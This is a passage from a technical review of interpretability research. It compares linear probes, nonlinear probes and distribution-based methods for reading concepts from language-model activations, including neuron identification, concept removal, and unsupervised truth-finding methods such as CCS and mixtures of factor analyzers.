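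For example, in a version with one coordinate and two symbols, +1 and −1, the first token is multiplied by 1, the second by 0.4 and the third by 0.16, so the sequence (+1, −1, +1) becomes 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76. The sum is positive, so the first token must be +1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the second token is −1. Adding 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is +1. The GRUs could remove each token's contribution in this way because they received each token they produced as their next input.

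The eight possible sequences give eight values between −1.56 and 1.56. When the sequences are sorted by value, the third token alternates between −1 and +1, so a single threshold can classify it correctly for at most five of the eight. If the values were plotted as one histogram for each third token, each histogram would have four spikes, and the spikes of one would fall between those of the other.

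To test the different explanations, the researchers changed the stored token at chosen positions and checked whether the network then produced the new sequence. They also trained probes to recover the whole sequence from the final vector. The success rates were:

| Coordinates in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Changing a token* | | | | | | |
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
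| Subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| *Recovering the sequence* | | | | | | |
| Linear probe | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| MLP probe | 2% | 4% | 55% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion probe | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the network with 64 coordinates, the final vector contained nearly the whole sequence, and changing the onion layers changed the output as predicted, but even the MLP probe recovered only 4% of sequences. A general-purpose nonlinear probe can therefore miss information that the network uses. The probes were capable of the task, since on networks of the same size trained without feeding their outputs back in, the linear probe recovered 89% of sequences and the MLP 95%.

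Csordás and colleagues made this discovery by studying the networks' gates, which control how much of each new token enters the memory, rather than from histograms. They noticed that the small networks' gates closed gradually and all together, whereas the largest network's closed sharply at different times. It's also unclear how far the result extends. Larger GRUs mostly had linear codes, and the researchers suspect that transformers could learn onion representations but did not test this.

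### Features that need more than one direction

Days of the week have a circular order, which a single direction cannot represent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models represent the days in a circle, and used the shape of the joint distribution of activations to search for other features of this kind.

Not every cloud of points in a plane counts as a two-dimensional feature. It may just be two independent features plotted together, such as latitude and longitude, or several features that are never active at the same time, such as breeds of dog. Engels and colleagues designed a test for each possibility:

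- **Separability:** Rotate the plane through 1,000 angles and estimate the mutual information between the two axes at each angle. If the lowest value is near zero, some rotation splits the cloud into two independent features.
- **Mixture:** Look for a line such that as many points as possible lie very close to it, within a tenth of their root-mean-square distance from it. If the share is large, much of the cloud may belong to a simpler feature.

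A circle should do well on both tests. Its two coordinates are uncorrelated, but they are dependent at every rotation because x² + y² always equals the squared radius. Also, no line passes close to most of its points.

The researchers looked for candidates in GPT-2 by grouping SAE features with similar directions into 1,000 clusters. They rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, projected them onto up to four planes and averaged each of the cluster's two test scores over these planes. In a ranking that combined the two scores, days of the week came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. The search used no labels, but the researchers had already spotted these three circles by eye. A different way of combining the scores left days and years near the top but moved months to 105th.

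One-dimensional histograms would have been a poor way to find the circle. For seven equally spaced points on a circle, the projection onto every direction in the plane has a skewness of 0 and an excess kurtosis of −1.5, so no direction stands out. The kurtosis depends on which tokens one includes. If only 1% of tokens are days of the week and the rest lie at the centre, the excess kurtosis is 147 in every direction. A search for heavy tails could then find the plane without revealing that the points form a circle.

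One straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the others, so a linear probe for each day would work well. But the probes' accuracy would not show that the days lie in order around a circle. A researcher who already suspects a circle can find it with linear methods, by predicting the cosine and sine of each day's angle, but the joint distribution can suggest the circle to someone who hasn't thought to look for it.

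Engels and colleagues then tested whether the models use the circles. They gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they moved Mistral's activation to positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

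The circle found from SAE features also worked in a different layer. In layer 8 of Mistral, it was slightly less effective than a circle fitted with labels, shifting the model towards the new answer by 2.01 logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities) instead of 2.58. When the researchers used the same two circles in layer 6, the SAE circle still shifted the model by 2.32, while the labelled one had almost no effect. This is some evidence that structure found without labels can generalise better than a fitted probe.

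But a circle doesn't prove that the model uses it. GPT-2 has clear circles for days and months but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Most of the other high-scoring clusters had no obvious interpretation, and the researchers could not tell whether they had failed to understand these clusters or the tests had picked up structure that doesn't mean much.

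### How much do nonlinear probes gain in language models?

If the classes in real language models often had similar means but different shapes, nonlinear probes should clearly beat linear ones. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) compared the two at detecting harmful prompts, using about 87,000 prompts for training and validation and 1,700 for testing. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a probe catches with the share of the prompts it flags that are harmful.

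| Model | Linear | Quadratic (bilinear) | MLP | Fifth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The largest gain over the linear probe was about 1.5 points. For Qwen, the fifth-degree polynomial was 1.85 points better than the linear probe on the validation prompts but only 0.04 better on the test prompts. Gains were larger for some categories of harmful prompt, up to 10% in certain models. All of these probes used activations averaged over each prompt's tokens, which removed most of the information about how the tokens differed.

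Several studies from 2026 found similarly small differences:

- *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) looked for signs of students' misconceptions. With 565 examples, an MLP did worse than a linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. With 15,384 examples of a related task, it did better in all 12, but by at most 0.032 in F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The study of medical statements found an average gain of 0.037 in AUROC, and in 15 of 16 comparisons the confidence intervals overlapped.
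- *MedProb* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. Switching to an MLP raised accuracy from 81.4% to 81.6% in one model and lowered it from 81.3% to 80.9% in another.
- *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions about which models and layers encode direction.

These results limit how much the shape of a class's distribution could add for these properties. If a well-trained nonlinear probe gains one point over a linear one, a statistic of the same activations is unlikely to gain much more. Erasing linear information also makes a model's predictions much worse. When Belrose and colleagues removed the differences in mean between parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions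 left the loss at 0.69.

One exception is a task that involves agreement between tokens, where Lee and Kondor found that a quadratic probe with a single product term beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC across several sizes of Pythia. It makes sense that agreement would need a product. If two tokens each have a value of +1 or −1, equally often, neither value alone shows whether they match, but their product is +1 when they do and −1 when they don't.

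The choice of properties may also favour linear probes. Researchers usually probe for properties they can name and expect to find, and a decade of work with linear probes has shaped those expectations. Small gains over linear probes on these properties don't rule out that the network encodes other properties nonlinearly, which is one reason to fit mixture models to activations without labels.

A nonlinear probe can also be useful when it is no more accurate than a linear one. Zhu and Khalili's linear probe classified harmful prompts correctly 92.9% of the time, and their quadratic probes did so 88.9% to 94.7% of the time. They also used probes for steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering with a linear probe moves every activation in the same direction, while with a quadratic probe the direction depends on the activation's current position.

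On a benchmark of common misconceptions, Llama-2-7B scored 20.4 for truthful and informative answers with quadratic steering and 13.3 with linear steering. Replacing the quadratic probe's varying directions with their average lowered the score to 13.5, so the improvement came from adjusting the direction to each activation. However, steering along the difference between the class means, which requires no trained probe, scored 18.8.

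## Do concept-by-concept distributions describe texts and neurons better than simpler summaries?

Even if a distribution adds little to a well-trained probe, it might still describe a text or a neuron better than the one-number summaries researchers often use, such as an average or a count of positive values. The person who wrote the 2024 forum post ran the most direct test of this in January 2025, trying to identify a sentence's subject and style from a histogram of its activations.

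### Classifying sentences by their pooled values

The test reused the sentences and models from the earlier distribution fits. Of the 200 sentences for each pairing of a subject with an attribute, the author used 160 for training and 40 for testing. For each pairing and layer, the author pooled the residual-stream values and estimated their density with a kernel method, which places a small bell curve on every observed value and adds the curves up. A test sentence's score for a pairing was then

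score = Σ over layers Σ over values log(p(v) + ε)

where p(v) is the pairing's density at the value v, and ε is a small constant that stops a single unfamiliar value from making the score infinitely low. The classifier picked the pairing with the highest score. The author also scored subjects and attributes separately, so a guess could have the right subject and the wrong attribute.

A second version used only values from the small bumps in the tails, often tens of the many hundreds of values in a layer. The number of these values varied between sentences, so this version averaged their log-likelihoods within each layer. A layer with three or fewer such values received the minimum score, log ε.

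Using only the tails raised the average F1 score by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes in the three GPT-2 models and Pythia-1b. It failed almost entirely in Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, and the author could not explain why. Japanese had very high scores in all the models, while Spanish and text in capital letters had moderately high ones. Many subjects scored between 0.2 and 0.35.

The subject scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier can raise its F1 for a subject by predicting that subject too often. With ten equally common subjects, random guessing gives an F1 of about 0.1, but always answering "American football" gives 0.18 for that subject, because it catches every football sentence and is right a tenth of the time. The real classifier wrongly assigned sentences from many pairings to the same few. The author linked the high scores of the two best subjects,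 American football and effective altruism, partly to this problem, which was weaker in the tails-only version.

The classifier also may not have needed the shape of the distribution, since a difference in scale could be enough. Suppose that a vector's 768 values are independent Gaussian draws, and that values from one kind of text are typically 10% larger than values from another. A classifier could then identify the kind of text from the length of a single vector about 97% of the time.

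The author suggested that the models might use "magnitude coding", in which extreme values carry meaning regardless of their position in the vector. But the bumps in the tails may come from outlier coordinates. If the extreme values do too, their sizes indicate which coordinates they came from, and the classifier is in effect using a few particular coordinates.

Tokenisation may explain some of the best results. GPT-2's tokeniser, which was trained mostly on English text, breaks Japanese into many small pieces and often does the same to words in capitals. The classifier could be detecting unusual tokens instead of a language. The result for capitals fits this explanation, because those sentences are ordinary English apart from the capitalisation.

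The score also treats every value as independent evidence, although coordinates depend on each other and each layer passes on much of what it received. Evidence that many values share is therefore counted many times. A linear probe on the full vector could learn to correct for this, and it could also use which coordinate each value came from. The data-processing argument shows that the pooled values contain no information that the full vector lacks, so the useful question is how close the classifier comes to a probe. The author did not train a probe, so the post leaves this question open.

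### When two languages activate a neuron equally often

Other methods keep neurons separate and compare each neuron's distribution across labelled concepts. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* uses histograms to find language neurons. It measures the similarity between two languages by the area their histograms share, ∫ min(p_A(v), p_B(v)) dv. The established method takes the fraction of a neuron's values that are positive in each language, rescales these fractions to add up to 1 and computes their entropy, which is low when one language dominates.

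Suppose a neuron's activations fall into three ranges:

| | Below 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Total above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| Language B | 10% | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| Smaller of the two | 10% | 10% | 10% | |

The neuron activates 90% of the time in both languages, so the entropy is as high as possible and the established method detects no preference. But the overlap is only 10% + 10% + 10% = 30%.

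The study then splits its seven languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. If that overlap is below a threshold, about 40% in Llama-3.1-8B, the method assigns the neuron to the smaller group. If this neuron's activations for the other five languages were distributed like those for A, it would count as specific to B.

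However, a difference in means would find this neuron too. If typical values in the three ranges are −0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, the means are 0.54 and 1.24, which are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. Similarly, for the neurons the study selected in Llama, the mean in a neuron's own language was on average 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations from its mean in the others, depending on the language. Overlap has a clear advantage only when the means are close, as with a neuron that stays near 1.5 in one language and alternates between 0.5 and 2.5 in another.

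The size of the improvement also depends on the intervention. When the researchers replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average in the other languages, the histogram method's neurons did about 2.1 times as much total damage to the target language as the established method's, averaged over seven languages. When they set the activations to zero, as the established method normally does, the histogram method's neurons did slightly less total damage (an average rise in loss of 0.37, compared with 0.41). The histogram method selected fewer neurons (2,972, compared with 4,587), so each still did more damage on average. On a reading comprehension test, replacing activations with averages lowered accuracy in the target language by 4.9 points with the histogram method and 2.8 points with the established one. On an arithmetic test, it lowered accuracy by 9.4 and 7.0 points, respectively.

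Grouping languages did reveal neurons that single-language comparisons had missed. Only 27 neurons were specific to Chinese, and replacing their activations barely affected the model. But 232 neurons separated Chinese and Japanese as a group from the other five languages, and replacing their activations raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

The histogram method also depended less on where the researchers measured activations. In a gated MLP, the product of the gate's output and the second weighted sum is positive about half the time in every language, so counting positive values gives almost no information. The researchers measured selectivity by dividing the damage to the target language by the average damage to the others. When they selected neurons using the product instead of the gate's output, selectivity fell from 23 to 4.5 for the established counting method, but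 only from 274 to 194 for the histogram method. This is an advantage over counting, though comparing means might have it too.

A steering experiment supports the idea that many "English" neurons are really "not English" neurons. To switch the output from English to another language, the researchers set English neurons to their average in other languages and the target language's neurons to their average in that language. This worked 75% of the time with English neurons whose average on English text was negative, 15% with those whose average was positive, and 1% with the established method's neurons. For switching from another language to English, the negative group was the least effective, at 71% compared with 96% and 97% for the other two. Neurons that are nearly off in English and on in other languages would produce both results.

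### A change of script

Language neurons may respond to a language's writing system more than to the language itself. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by converting sentences from Hindi, Japanese, Russian and other languages into the Latin alphabet. It then used the established counting method to find language neurons for the original and the romanised text.

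The two sets overlapped little, with a Jaccard similarity (shared neurons divided by neurons in either set) typically below 0.3. The romanised text shared almost no language neurons with English. In Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity peaked at about 0.3 in the middle layers, so the difference lasted well beyond the token embeddings. Shuffling the words of each sentence had much less effect. These results make it more likely that the pooled classifier succeeded with Japanese because of the Japanese script. Trying the classifier on romanised Japanese sentences could test this.

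Romanisation also affected some summaries of neuron activity more than others. Mean activations, averaged over neurons and languages, stayed roughly the same, but the probability that a language neuron was active shifted clearly, as did the entropy of its activation rates across languages. In MLP neurons, the probability tended to rise and the entropy to fall, while the direction varied for SAE features. These shifts also appeared in neurons shared by the original and romanised sets, so they did not come only from selecting different neurons.

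Such a change can leave a neuron's mean the same. For example, a neuron that equals 2 on 10% of tokens and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 0.2, as does one that equals 0.5 on 40% of tokens and 0 elsewhere. But Verma and colleagues averaged over many neurons, so increases in some could have cancelled decreases in others. Comparing the means neuron by neuron might still have detected romanisation. They did detect it with the share of positive values, which is a simpler summary than a histogram. The entropy they measured describes how activity is spread over languages, not the shape of a neuron's activation distribution.

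### Giving each concept its own range

If two concepts activate a neuron at different strengths, it may be possible to remove one without disturbing the other. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, try this by giving each concept a range of values within each neuron. They compute the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ over texts with the concept, then set the neuron to zero only when its value lies between μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ. The simpler baseline sets the neuron to zero whatever its value.

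Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream near the end of the model, not MLP neurons. For each concept, they selected the coordinates with the largest average absolute activation, taking the top 50% in GPT-2 and BERT and the top 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. They then measured how well the models still classified news articles into four topics (AG News), short texts into six emotions and encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBpedia). The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

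| Model | Dataset | Target concept, whole neuron | Target concept, range | Other concepts, whole neuron | Other concepts, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | AG News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| | Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| | DBpedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama | AG News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| | Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| | DBpedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

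Both methods removed the target concept about equally well, but using ranges did less harm to other concepts, except in BERT, where neither method reduced accuracy on them. Using ranges also did less harm to general text prediction. It raised Llama's perplexity from 7.0 to about 8, while setting whole neurons to zero raised it to between 11.6 and 12.8.

The losses in Llama are still very large for a method meant to target a single concept, because the ranges are wide. If two concepts have Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation, the range for one contains 69% of the other's values when their means are two standard deviations apart, and 31% when they are three apart. Haider and colleagues found that the distributions for a pair of emotions overlapped by more than 75% in about 42% of cases in Llama, and by less than 25% in only 4%.

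Part of the advantage over whole neurons may come from changing fewer values. Setting an equal number of randomly chosen values to zero would show how much the choice of range matters.

The method also uses only the mean and standard deviation of each distribution, ignoring the rest of its shape. Haider and colleagues justify this by showing that the values for each concept are close to Gaussian. In Llama, more than 91% of coordinates passed their test on every dataset. But the test only requires a coordinate's cumulative distribution to stay within 0.1 of a Gaussian's. Uniform distributions, which differ by at most 0.06, and Laplace distributions would also pass. The average kurtosis, between 3.2 and 4.0 compared with 3 for a Gaussian, is better evidence that the distributions are nearly Gaussian with somewhat heavy tails. If so, the mean and standard deviation already describe most of what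 a histogram for one concept would show.

### Weighing each value by its posterior probability

In the example with languages A and B, a range would not help. B has a mean of 1.24 and a standard deviation of 0.54, so its range runs from about −0.1 to 2.6 and covers almost every value in both languages. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, use more of the distribution. For each value x of a neuron, they estimate the probability that it came from the target concept, treating all concepts as equally likely beforehand:

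π(x) = p(x | target) / Σ p(x | concept)

The sum runs over all the concepts, including the target. Within the same range of 2.5 standard deviations, the method multiplies the neuron's value by 1 − π(x). When removing B in the example, it keeps 11% of a value between 1 and 2, because the posterior probability of B is 80/(80 + 10), or 89%. It keeps 89% of a value between 0 and 1.

They compared this with setting whole neurons to zero, with ranges, with a milder version of ranges and with AURA, a 2024 method that reduces each neuron to one number. AURA computes how well the neuron separates the target concept from the others, measured by AUROC, and shrinks all of the neuron's values by the same factor. The tests covered five datasets, using both the ordinary coordinates of Gemma-2-2B and the features of four SAEs for the same model. On AG News, the results for the ordinary coordinates and one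 of the SAEs were:

| Representation | Method | Accuracy loss, target (points) | Accuracy loss, others (points) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coordinates | Posterior | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| | AURA | 15.1 | 3.9 | 2.13 |
| | Range | 27.6 | 19.4 | 1.03 |
| | Whole neuron | 28.4 | 18.7 | 16.91 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Posterior | 62.4 | 2.2 | 0.23 |
| | AURA | 59.3 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
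| | Range | 67.2 | 8.5 | 0.54 |
| | Whole neuron | 67.4 | 7.1 | 4.76 |

The posterior method, which uses the full distribution, raised perplexity the least in all 25 combinations of dataset and representation. Fereidouni and colleagues also subtract the average accuracy loss on other concepts from the loss on the target concept. By this measure, the posterior method beat AURA on all five datasets with ordinary coordinates, but AURA did better in 13 of 20 cases with SAE features. On accuracy, one number per neuron was therefore often enough once an SAE had separated the concepts.

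In some cases, perplexity was also low because the method removed less of the target concept. With ordinary coordinates on DBpedia, the method lowered accuracy on the target by 12.6 points, while setting whole neurons to zero lowered it by 36.4. Adjusting each method to remove the same amount of the target concept would make the comparison fairer.

The results were similar for a second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, except on a dataset of parts of speech. On that dataset, with SAE features, the posterior method raised perplexity by 7.1 and AURA raised it by 2.5.

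Fereidouni and colleagues also used the distributions to score how well a layer separates concepts. The score is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the concepts' distributions, averaged over all neurons, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones. On DBpedia, Gemma's ordinary coordinates scored 0.41 and the SAEs 0.54 to 0.68. Across models and datasets, higher scores correlated with more selective removal, at 0.77 for the average of the four partial methods and 0.66 for removing whole neurons.

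That correlation includes both ordinary coordinates and SAE features, so other improvements from SAEs could contribute to it. The score also favours rarely active features, because a feature that is active for only one concept gets the maximum score of 1. A difference in means divided by the standard deviation might predict selective removal just as well.

### The missing probe

These methods beat counts of positive values and interventions on whole neurons, and the posterior method sometimes beat a single AUROC per neuron. None of the comparisons included a probe trained on the full activation vector to recognise the same concepts. Such a probe would be much harder to beat, because it can combine many neurons that each tell the concepts apart only slightly better than chance. If 100 independent neurons each have means 0.3 standard deviations apart for two concepts, each neuron's two distributions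 overlap by 88%. A search for distinct histograms would miss all of these neurons, but a linear probe that sums their activations would be right 93% of the time.

Haider and colleagues used a linear probe only to rank coordinates by the size of their weights. In GPT-2, setting the top-ranked coordinates to zero lowered accuracy on the target emotion by 5 points, while doing the same to the coordinates with the largest activations lowered it by 74 points. The smaller drop is only weak evidence about what the probe could decode. A coordinate with small values needs a larger weight to influence a probe as much as one with large values, so ranking by weight can favour coordinates whose removal hardly changes the vector.

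The paper's closest comparison with a full-vector method used steering in Llama. Steering subtracted a multiple of the difference between the target concept's mean activation and the mean for the other concepts. For most concepts, this removed the target about as well as ranges did but raised perplexity much more, and for one concept it had little effect. Projecting the same direction out of the activations destroyed both the target and the other concepts. Ranges therefore did better than these two uses of a single direction. But this does not show that ranges describe the concepts better than a probe would, because an intervention can fail even when a direction identifies a concept accurately.

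## Can distributions reveal structure or anomalies that nobody has labelled?

A probe on the full activation vector is hard to outperform, but training one requires labelled examples of what it should detect, and sometimes nobody has them. People can't label answers to questions that no human can check, and a researcher looking for a new kind of misbehaviour in a model has no examples of it. Unlabelled activations are plentiful, though, and they may form clusters or contain outliers that nobody has labelled. In principle, the case for using distribution shape is strongest here, because the main alternative, a probe, can't be trained without labels.

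### Looking for two clusters

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out, without using labelled answers, which statements a language model represents as true. They turned each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair by adding "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other, so that one version is true and the other is false. They recorded the activation at the last token of each version. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", which removes most of the effect of the word itself. For each question, they calculated the difference c between the two resulting activations.

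If the model represents truth along some direction, c should point one way along it when the answer is yes and the other way when the answer is no. The projections should then form two humps, one on each side of zero. Bimodal salience search looks for a direction θ like this by minimising

L(θ) = [var(θ·c where θ·c < 0) + var(θ·c where θ·c ≥ 0)] / var(θ·c)

The loss is 0 if the projections take just two values, one on each side of zero. For distributions centred at zero, it is 0.5 if uniform, 0.73 if Gaussian and 1 if Laplace. The method is a form of projection pursuit, but it avoids the heavy tails that a search for high kurtosis would favour.

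The paper's simpler alternative to bimodal salience search is PCA, which picks the direction with the most variance. Burns and colleagues point out that this criterion is somewhat arbitrary, because a network could stretch its activations along one direction and shrink the weights that read them without changing its behaviour. Suppose one direction has clusters at +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has a single Gaussian cluster with a standard deviation of 2. PCA ranks the second direction higher because its variance is 4, compared with 1.04 for the first, while bimodal salience search ranks the first higher because its loss is 0.08, compared with 0.73 for the second.

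The paper's main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses logic instead of shape. It trains a linear probe that gives each version a probability p of being true, and minimises the average of

[p(Yes) + p(No) − 1]² + min{p(Yes), p(No)}²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from answering 50% to everything. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the results were:

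| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers, adjusted to be half yes and half no | 67.2% |
| Top principal component | 70.1% |
| Bimodal salience search | 70.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

Looking for two clusters therefore worked, but on average it was only 0.1 points better than looking for high variance. It was much better in a sixth model, T0, at 79.0% compared with 65.3%. The averages exclude T0 because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

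These accuracies also depend on two choices the researchers made. The methods split the questions into two groups but don't identify which group is "yes", so the researchers reported the accuracy of whichever assignment did better. They also balanced the datasets so that both answers were equally common.

One experiment suggested that a model's activations could be more reliable than its answers. When the researchers put a series of absurd answers before each question, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of bimodal salience search rose from 80.0% to 83.4%. However, the model behaved similarly when the preceding answers were correct, so it may have done worse because the prompt was unusual rather than because it was imitating falsehoods.

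### The most prominent feature

Truth is not the only thing that can divide questions into two groups. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve a perfect CCS loss. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. A probe that gives h to the "Yes" version and 1 − h to the "No" version has a loss of

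(h + 1 − h − 1)² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that a linear probe could express it or that training would find it.

Bimodal salience search has a similar weakness. If there are fewer contrast pairs than dimensions, then for any split of the questions into two halves, there is usually a direction that puts one half at exactly +1 and the other at −1. That direction has zero loss even if the split is random. Testing it on new questions would expose a random split, but not one that follows a real but irrelevant property.

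Farquhar and colleagues showed that irrelevant properties are a problem in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method, separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts but did no better than chance at separating positive from negative reviews. CCS also separated the two words perfectly in many of 50 runs that differed only in their random starting points.

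In a more realistic version, the prompt for each review included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The methods learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. The researchers did not test bimodal salience search, but it should be vulnerable too, since a prominent distraction can produce two tight clusters.

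The random words mattered even though each contrast pair has the same word in both versions, so taking the difference should cancel it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest this is because models also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana". Suppose that, along some direction, changing the label from "negative" to "positive" adds 3 in "Banana" prompts but 1 in "Shed" prompts. The average difference is 2, and subtracting it leaves +1 for every "Banana" prompt and −1 for every "Shed" prompt, so bimodal salience search would give this direction a perfect score.

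Subtracting a separate average for each word would leave zero in both cases, and Laurito and colleagues built their method on this idea. They average the two activations in each contrast pair, which cancels whatever distinguishes the true version from the false one. They then cluster these averages and normalise each cluster separately before looking for a direction. In Mistral-7B with random words added, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and the accuracy of the top principal component from 51% to 81%. A supervised probe reached 94%.

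Cluster normalisation can remove a distraction that forms its own clusters. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't separate a model's own knowledge from the knowledge it attributes to a character. But they could not reproduce one of the earlier failures, in which the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. Both the original method and theirs were accurate on that task in three models.

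Distractions also occur in data that nobody has tampered with. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested prompting methods and probes, including CCS and PCA, for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). On a dataset of political claims, most methods detected whether a claim leaned left or right instead of whether it was true, even though the prompt asked about truth. In mathematics problems, adding signs of agreement with the user's opinion greatly reduced accuracy, while changing the tense of a sentence barely affected it. On sequences of computer commands that were either safe or malicious, the unsupervised methods did badly even with balanced data, partly because they responded to features such as length. Combining several probes sometimes helped, but no method was reliable.

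In a post accompanying their paper, Farquhar and colleagues were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment, and about 70% confident that the same was true of the wider family of methods based on consistency. They object to treating the result as knowledge. A direction along which activations form two clusters could still suggest a good hypothesis, which could be tested with a few labelled examples or an intervention.

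### Dividing activation space into regions

Searching for one pair of clusters uses only a small part of a distribution. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, modelled the whole distribution of activations at one layer as a collection of overlapping Gaussian regions. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), gives an activation x the probability density

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

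Here πₖ is the share of activations in region k, μₖ is the region's centre and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise common to all regions. The columns of Wₖ are the ten main directions in which activations vary within the region. Using only ten directions makes the model practical, because for Llama-3.1-8B they need 40,960 numbers per region, whereas a full covariance matrix would need about 8.4 million.

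The researchers used 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. They found starting centres by running k-means on 4 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to make 100 million activations as probable as possible.

To describe a new activation, MFA calculates the probability that it came from each region, using the same rule as the posterior method for removing concepts from neurons. The activation is roughly the centre of its most likely region plus an offset along that region's ten directions. Although each region is Gaussian, the whole distribution can have thousands of peaks.

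One of Llama's regions covered genres of fiction, with directions for fantasy, television and crime. A narrower region covered the word "National", and its directions separated sports leagues from political bodies. Broad concepts often spanned several regions. A language model compared each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours, and 61% shared a theme with at least one of them.

Shafran and colleagues compared MFA with other methods on a benchmark that tests whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that carries a particular variable. If it can, changing that part should change the model's answers as predicted. The variables were a place's continent, country and language, and the position of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The scores are percentages:

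| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | Mask (labels) | DAS (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
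| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs in every comparison and the supervised mask in five of the eight. On continents, it also beat DAS, which uses labels to learn which directions to change. MFA and the SAEs learned their components without labels, but a mask trained on labelled examples then selected the components for each variable, so their scores also depend on labels.

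With only MFA's region centres, Gemma's scores for continent, language and country stayed almost the same, so knowing an activation's region seems to be enough for these variables. The score for answer position fell from 80% to 39%, so the directions within regions also mattered for this variable. K-means also provides centres, so it would be a useful baseline for the first three.

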